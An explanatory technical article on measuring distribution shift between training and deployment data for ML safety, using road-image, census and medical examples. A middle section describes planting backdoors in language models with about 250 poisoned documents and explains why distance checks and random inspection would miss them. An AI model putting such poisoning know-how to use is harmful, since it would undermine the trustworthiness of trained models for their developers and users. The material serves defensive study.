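Combinations do matter for newer kinds of model. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026) describes tests in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had to combine operations they had learned. On one benchmark, they performed worse the more the frequencies of pairs of operations differed between training and testing. Part of the decline came from fewer different combinations in training, but a significant part remained after the researchers corrected for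 this.

The choice of features limits all such methods. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) point out that combinatorial testing works only as well as the engineers' list of features and values. If nobody records whether pedestrians use wheelchairs, a dataset without wheelchair users can have perfect coverage.

### Faults that both datasets share

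Total variation distance compares two sets of records, and both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the same annotators label the training and deployment images and overlook one pedestrian in 20, mostly people in dark clothes at night. The joint distribution of images and labels is the same in both datasets, so the distance is 0. A model that learns the annotators' habit perfectly has no measured errors but misses 5% of pedestrians.

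The way images are collected can keep a danger out of both datasets. If a car maker records both with vehicles that stay in the garage during heavy storms, neither contains any storms, and the measured distance between them can be 0. If such storms make up 2% of real driving, the true distance between either dataset and real driving is at least 0.02, and more data from the same vehicles would not reveal it.

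The remedy for bad labels is to have other people check a random sample against better evidence. If 300 checked labels are all correct, the error rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This works only if the checkers can find the right answer, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that test cases for machine learning often have no reliable answer.

Two testing methods do not need correct labels. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as brightening an image slightly, and checks whether the answer stays the same. Differential testing gives the same input to several models and checks whether their answers differ. Neither method would necessarily reveal that a model overlooks some pedestrians. A model can miss the same person in the original and the brighter image, and several models that learned from the same labels can all make the same mistake.

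A dataset can also match deployment but be far too small. In the road example, 20 images could match the deployment frequencies exactly, with nine clear days, five clear nights, three wet days and three wet nights. Their observed distance from deployment would be 0, but nobody could train a reliable hazard detector from scratch on 20 images. Accounting for sampling error would show that such a small sample is weak evidence about its source, but engineers would still have to find out how many examples the model needs by training on increasing amounts of data and measuring the errors.

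### Poisoned data

An attacker can exploit the fact that small changes to a dataset have little effect on the distance. If malicious examples from a distribution R replace a random share ε of the training data, the new distribution is (1 − ε)P + εR, and

TV(P, (1 − ε)P + εR) = ε · TV(P, R) ≤ ε

This matters for language models because much of their training text comes from public websites, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much malicious text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tried to make them produce meaningless text whenever the phrase appeared.

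The attack worked with 250 malicious documents at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work reliably at any size. In these experiments, success depended on the number of malicious documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

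| Model | Share of training text in 250 documents | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | 0.000035 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 0.0000016 |

Any practical limit on total variation distance would accept both datasets, and the more clean text a dataset contains, the more easily it passes. Random inspection would not work much better. If ordinary documents are about as long as the malicious ones, inspectors would have to read about 1.9 million documents from the largest dataset to have a 95% chance of finding at least one malicious document.

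The attack is consistent with the bounded-loss inequality, which applies to a single trained model and does not limit how much a change in the training data can change the model. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so its average loss stays low until someone uses the phrase. An attacker can include the phrase in every request, which makes the deployment distribution very different from the one the engineers tested.

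The share of bad data does affect how much a model's general quality suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to ε^a, where the exponent a changed with model size and length of training.

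If the model's optimal settings responded smoothly to the corruption, the exponent a would normally be 2, and cutting the corrupted share by a factor of 100 would cut the damage by a factor of 10,000. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In one version of that model, the exponent is 1.5 if data are plentiful, so the same reduction would cut the damage by a factor of 1,000. If data are not plentiful, the exponent is about 0.67 and the factor is only about 22. In either case, the damage approaches zero as the corrupted share does, so a very small distance is more reassuring about average quality than about backdoors.

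Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 2025 result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safety measures, which earlier research found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, though at different rates in different runs.

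Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because attackers must choose their documents before defenders inspect the dataset and the finished model. It would therefore be useful for defenders to check where documents come from, search for suspicious ones and test the model for hidden behaviour. Even one malicious source can matter, so defenders have to examine individual documents and sources instead of the overall distribution.

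## Large distances that do no harm

A dataset can be far from its deployment distribution and still be safe to use. Total variation distance measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, but a model's errors depend on where that probability moves. Engineers sometimes increase the distance to include more examples of dangerous conditions.

### The direction of a shift

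Suppose the car maker in the road example also sells its cars in a dry region, where no images show wet roads. The table compares the distribution of images from this region, Q′, with the deployment distribution Q.

| | Training, P | Deployment, Q | Dry region, Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (1% error) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Clear night (2% error) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wet day (5% error) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
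| Wet night (20% error) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Distance from training | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average error | 2.6% | 4.7% | 1.25% |

Q and Q′ are equally far from the training distribution, but the model's error nearly doubles under Q and halves under Q′. The bounded-loss inequality allows both changes because it limits only the size of a change. A test with the limit of 0.126, derived earlier from a permitted error of 5%, would reject the training data for use under either Q or Q′, although the error stays below 5% under both.

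Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a general rule for models whose answers are either right or wrong. Let M be the set of all pairs of inputs and correct answers that the model gets wrong. The error rate is the probability of M, so

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Q(M) − P(M)

The model's error is the probability of M, the set of examples it gets wrong, so the error rises if the shift moves probability into M and falls if it moves probability out. Moving probability among examples that the model gets right doesn't change the error but counts fully towards total variation distance. The distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, and M is only one event, so the error usually changes by much less than the distance.

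One example uses US census records from 1994. The task is to predict whether a person has a high income, with records of men as the reference data and records of women as the deployment data. Working hours and occupations differed sharply between the two groups, but accuracy rose from 82.0% for men to 91.4% for women. A smaller share of women had high incomes, so the answer "low income" was correct more often.

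A shift can harm some people even when accuracy rises. The model could reach 91.4% accuracy while missing many of the women with high incomes, which would matter if a bank used it to decide on loans. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* calls a shift harmful if it raises the expected loss too far above its normal level, so the result depends on which mistakes the loss counts and whose losses are averaged. According to *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, earlier tests for harmful shifts measured only overall performance.

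### Locating a model's errors

To use the rule, engineers need to know roughly where M is. *Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find it from labelled test data. Engineers mark whether the model got each test example right, then train a decision tree to predict these marks. The tree splits the data into groups by simple rules, such as "has a doctorate and works for a private employer". A group counts as risky if the model is less accurate on it than overall, and engineers retrain the model only if risky groups become more common in use.

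In the road example, the risky groups are wet days and wet nights. The model needs retraining under Q, where their combined share rises from 15% to 30%, but not under Q′, where it falls to 0. Engineers have to compare each group separately, because a shift from wet days to wet nights would raise the error while leaving the combined share at 15%. In tests on several datasets, the method was about as accurate as other approaches and used fewer resources.

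Test data may contain too few examples of a group, or none, to measure the model's accuracy on it. One version of the method therefore has experts label a random sample of live data first. Dong and colleagues also assume pure covariate shift, meaning that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. If correct answers did change, a safe group could become risky without any change in its share of the data.

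Some shifts exist only in the records. If a faulty rain sensor reports wet roads twice as often as before, the recorded conditions shift by 0.15, but the images and the model's errors on them stay the same. But if the model uses the sensor's reading as an input, the fault could cause errors even though the weather hasn't changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from faulty data processing. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on data with known labels, then estimates the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates.

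### A detector designed to ignore harmless shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect harmful shifts without any deployment labels. They tested two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL, which learn from millions of artificial tables how to make predictions from a new table. Such a network receives labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels without further training.

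The CALD detector uses 128 labelled reference rows and a batch of 128 unlabelled rows from deployment. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict the correct labels on the reference rows and to make predictions on the batch that differ from its original ones. If the batch resembles the reference data, these aims conflict and the loss on the reference rows stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the network can change its predictions there without getting the reference rows wrong, so the loss falls further. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs with unshifted batches.

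The researchers compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, as it did on seven of the datasets. The table, calculated from their results, gives the average share of batches that raised an alarm. All thresholds allow alarms on about 5% of unshifted batches.

| Detector | Seven harmful shifts | Seven other shifts |
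|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell the datasets apart | 89% | 91% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 83% |
| The model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The trained classifier, whose accuracy gives a lower bound on total variation distance, raised alarms about as often for the other shifts as for the harmful ones. CALD with TabICL did best, but only slightly better than a much simpler measure, the model's highest class probability.

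In the four cases where CALD had its lowest false-alarm rates, including both networks on the census records, the loss on the reference rows usually moved in the opposite direction from the one CALD looks for. On the census records, the loss separated shifted from unshifted batches perfectly, but it rose instead of falling, so CALD raised no alarm. All four cases used the smallest retraining steps, and the researchers had used known shifted data to help choose the step size for each dataset. Part of CALD's apparent tolerance of harmless shifts may therefore come from its settings. Nguyen and colleagues report similar detection on average with a step size fixed in advance, as real use would require.

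The label "harmless" is also debatable for some of the datasets. The limit of 4.8 points is the largest drop in accuracy that chance could explain with 1,280 test rows. Ten times as many rows would lower the limit to 1.5 points, and four of the seven other shifts would then count as harmful. One of these four used a Portuguese bank's sales calls from before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, and accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.9%. CALD raised an alarm on nearly every batch from this dataset, which many users would want.

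Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a harmless shift by moving the inputs parallel to the boundary between two classes. CALD could hardly detect a move of 0.7 standard deviations but detected moves of 2.1 and 7.1. For normal distributions, these moves correspond to total variation distances of about 0.27, 0.71 and almost 1. The researchers conclude that no monitor based on features alone can track harm perfectly, because such a monitor also responds to changes outside M. They propose also checking whether the model's average confidence has dropped. This check works only if the model's confidence remains accurate on the new data, and verifying that requires labels.

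### Nearly identical examples

Two datasets can be at the maximum distance even if nobody can see a difference between them. Suppose a car's new camera always sets one corner pixel to a brightness of 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, while the old camera always set it to 0, and the images are otherwise the same. The camera can always be identified from that pixel, so the total variation distance is 1, but hardly any model would make different mistakes on the new images.

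Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. If engineers measure the difference between two images by adding up the differences in brightness over all pixels, with 255 steps as one unit, each old image has a twin only 1/255 away. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is then about 0.004. To infer anything about errors from this, the engineers have to assume that the loss changes by at most some amount L per unit of distance between examples. The best pairing of old and new examples then gives

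|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ L · W(P, Q)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. Each pair's losses differ by at most L times the distance between its two examples, and averaging over the pairs gives the result. If L is 10, the average loss can change by at most 0.04. If L is 255, it can change by 1, which guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1.

The assumption fails for a plain count of errors. As an image changes gradually, a classifier's answer flips at some point and the loss jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite L is large enough. Engineers can instead use a loss that varies smoothly with the model's probabilities, or compare average errors under different conditions. In the earlier temperature example, suppose the average error changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per degree. The one-degree shift then changes the error by at most 0.2 points, although its total variation distance is 1. The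 summer shift changes it by at most 0.6 points. But if errors rise sharply when roads freeze, L has to be large enough to cover the change around 0 degrees, which makes the guarantee much weaker at every temperature.

The measure of similarity must also account for the correct answers. A distant pedestrian may fill only a few pixels, so two images can be almost identical and still require different answers. If engineers treat such images as nearly the same, even a model that is always right on one kind of image can fail on the other. The restricted divergence of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't require choosing units, and it would be unaffected by the corner pixel if no available model relied on it.

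### Collecting more of the dangerous cases

Safety engineers have good reasons to choose training data that do not match deployment. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, contrasts their approach with that of machine learning teams, who usually gather data from as many sources as possible, often data that others collected for different purposes. Safety engineers first define where a system will operate and list the scenarios it may meet there. For a truck on a motorway, one scenario is a vehicle cutting in from the left, and the hazards include a collision or driving off the road. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and design the system to keep the risk acceptable, for example at one death in 100 million hours.

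Dietterich argues that engineers should collect training data in the same way, scenario by scenario, with extra examples of hazardous situations. The goal is a model that is accurate in every condition, regardless of how often it occurs in real driving.

Suppose the car maker follows this advice and collects equal numbers of images of all four road conditions. This balanced set is at a distance of 0.20 from Q and the original data are at 0.15, so with a limit of 0.18 the original data would pass and the balanced set would fail. But 25% of the balanced images show wet nights, up from 5% in the original data. If the extra examples cut the error on wet nights from 20% to 10%, and having fewer images of clear days raised the error on clear days from 1% to 2%, the average error in use would fall from 4.7% to 3.65%.

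The largest density ratio ranks the two datasets better here. No condition is more than 1.8 times as common in deployment as in the balanced set, compared with 3 times for the original data.

The balanced set gives the wrong average error at first, because it contains too many wet nights. With the new error rates, the plain average over its test images is 4.75%. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each image's loss by the density ratio, which is 1.8 for clear days, 1 for clear nights and 0.6 for both wet conditions:

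0.25 × (1.8 × 2% + 1 × 2% + 0.6 × 5% + 0.6 × 10%) = 3.65%

A reweighted balanced set can measure the error in use more precisely than a sample with the deployment mix. For the original model and 1,000 test images, the standard error is 0.56 percentage points with the balanced set, 0.64 with the deployment mix and 0.95 with the original mix. The balanced set is the most precise because it has more images of wet nights, where the error rate is most uncertain.

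The same idea can be used to estimate rare risks in simulation. Dietterich describes a test of a system that detects runways. Only 0.6% of ordinary simulated cases ended in failure, so most of the simulation produced uninformative successes. A method that searched for failures found them in 57.2% of its cases, so the distance between its cases and normal operation was at least 0.57. After reweighting, the estimated probability of failure was 0.58%, close to the 0.6% from ordinary simulation.

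Training on deliberately difficult cases can also improve a model. In a driving simulation that Dietterich cites, software altered the paths of other vehicles to provoke accidents, which increased collisions by 376%. Retraining on both the original data and the new cases reduced the collision rate to 17.7%. That is still high, but these cases are far more dangerous than normal driving.

Reweighting also works for a medical model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Suppose only 5% of a clinic's patients have the disease, so the distance between the training data and the clinic's data is 0.45. If the model gives a patient a 90% probability of having the disease, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the clinic's odds of 5 to 95 gives about 0.47 to 1, a probability of 32%. This correction is exact if the model's probabilities are accurate for the training data and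 the two datasets differ only by label shift, meaning that the proportion of sick patients changes but the distribution of features within each group does not.

Reweighting requires reliable deployment frequencies and at least some examples of every condition, since no weight can make up for a missing one. If the car maker wrongly believed that wet nights made up 10% of driving instead of 15%, and clear days 50%, it would calculate an error of 3.75% for the original model instead of the true 4.7%. These requirements are harder to meet for general-purpose AI. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), Dietterich notes that it has no defined operational design domain outside narrow applications, so engineers have no complete list of scenarios to sample from.

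### Filtering as a shift

Removing harmful material from a dataset also moves its distribution. If a filter accepts a share α of the data, each accepted example becomes 1/α times as likely as before, and each rejected one drops to probability 0. The total loss of probability is the rejected share, so

TV(before, after) = 1 − α

A filter that removes 5% of a text collection because it is dangerous therefore moves the distribution by exactly 0.05. This is about 30,000 times the largest possible shift from the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. A monitor based on distance would be far more likely to object to the filter than to the attack. (Deleting 5% of the documents at random would not move the underlying distribution at all.)

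Whether a filter helps depends on what the deployment data contain. If 3% of a car maker's training images are black because someone left the lens cap on, removing them brings the training data closer to the deployment data. But if dirt often blocks the cameras in real traffic, removing images with blocked views has the opposite effect, and the model may never learn to recognise a blocked view.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to language models that reason at length before answering. Training for better reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. To restore refusals, they have a copy of the model write responses, keep those that a safety filter accepts, and train the model on them. If the filter accepts 98% of the responses to a harmless request, the bounded-loss inequality implies that the share of correct answers in the training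 material differs from the model's usual share by at most two percentage points. The finished model can differ by more if the training is imperfect.

The method is meant to cause a large shift in the model's responses to harmful requests. The filter would reject most of the model's usual responses to some of these requests, so Lee and colleagues add an instruction to refuse. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of harmful responses on one test fell from 52.7% to 28.7%, so the distribution of responses to these requests must have moved by at least 0.24 on average. The average score on four reasoning tests barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.4%. A limit of 0.1 on changes to the model's responses would have prevented this improvement in safety.

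### The cost of needless alarms

One argument for a strict limit is that missing a dangerous shift is much worse than stopping for a harmless one. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile whenever more than about 1% of detected shifts are dangerous.

Waiting for proof of harm can also take too long. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a model that decides only the cases it is confident about and is meant to get at least 95% of them right. Reviewers checked about 25 of these decisions in every 500 cases, and the system retrained the model only when the probability that accuracy was too low, based on these checks, reached 99%. Under two kinds of harmful drift, the first retraining typically came 1,924 and 2,792 cases after the change, and accuracy was below 95% in 86% and 93% of the 500-case periods after it. A lower threshold would have led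 to earlier retraining, but when labels are few, making this kind of trigger react sooner also causes more false alarms.

The defence assumes that stopping is safe, which is not always true. If a driver who takes over from the car misses 2% of hazards, an alarm in the dry region, where the model misses 1.25%, would make driving more dangerous. Rejecting the balanced dataset would also do harm if the car maker kept the original one and its higher error on wet nights. Even where nobody is at risk, needless alarms cost money. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) warns that detectors based only on the data distribution may trigger unnecessary retraining when examples move within their classes and the old classifier still works. Operators who see many such alarms may also ignore them.

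An alarm about distance is a better reason to investigate than to stop. In the comparison of detectors above, if half of all shifts were harmful, about half of the trained classifier's alarms would be justified, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of harm. It would still show that something had changed, and labelling a small sample could then settle many cases. In the dry region, 300 labelled images would contain about four errors, so the engineers could be 95% confident that the error rate was at most about 3%, below the permitted 5%. Under Q, the same number of images would contain about 14 errors and the error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, so the engineers would need more labels before they could accept the model.

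The response can also be milder than stopping the model. In the tests of the confident model, the strategies that did best under harmful drift only changed how confident it had to be before deciding a case on its own, without retraining it. For a harm that occurs once in a million cases, however, 300 labels provide almost no information, so a cautious response to a large distance is easier to justify.
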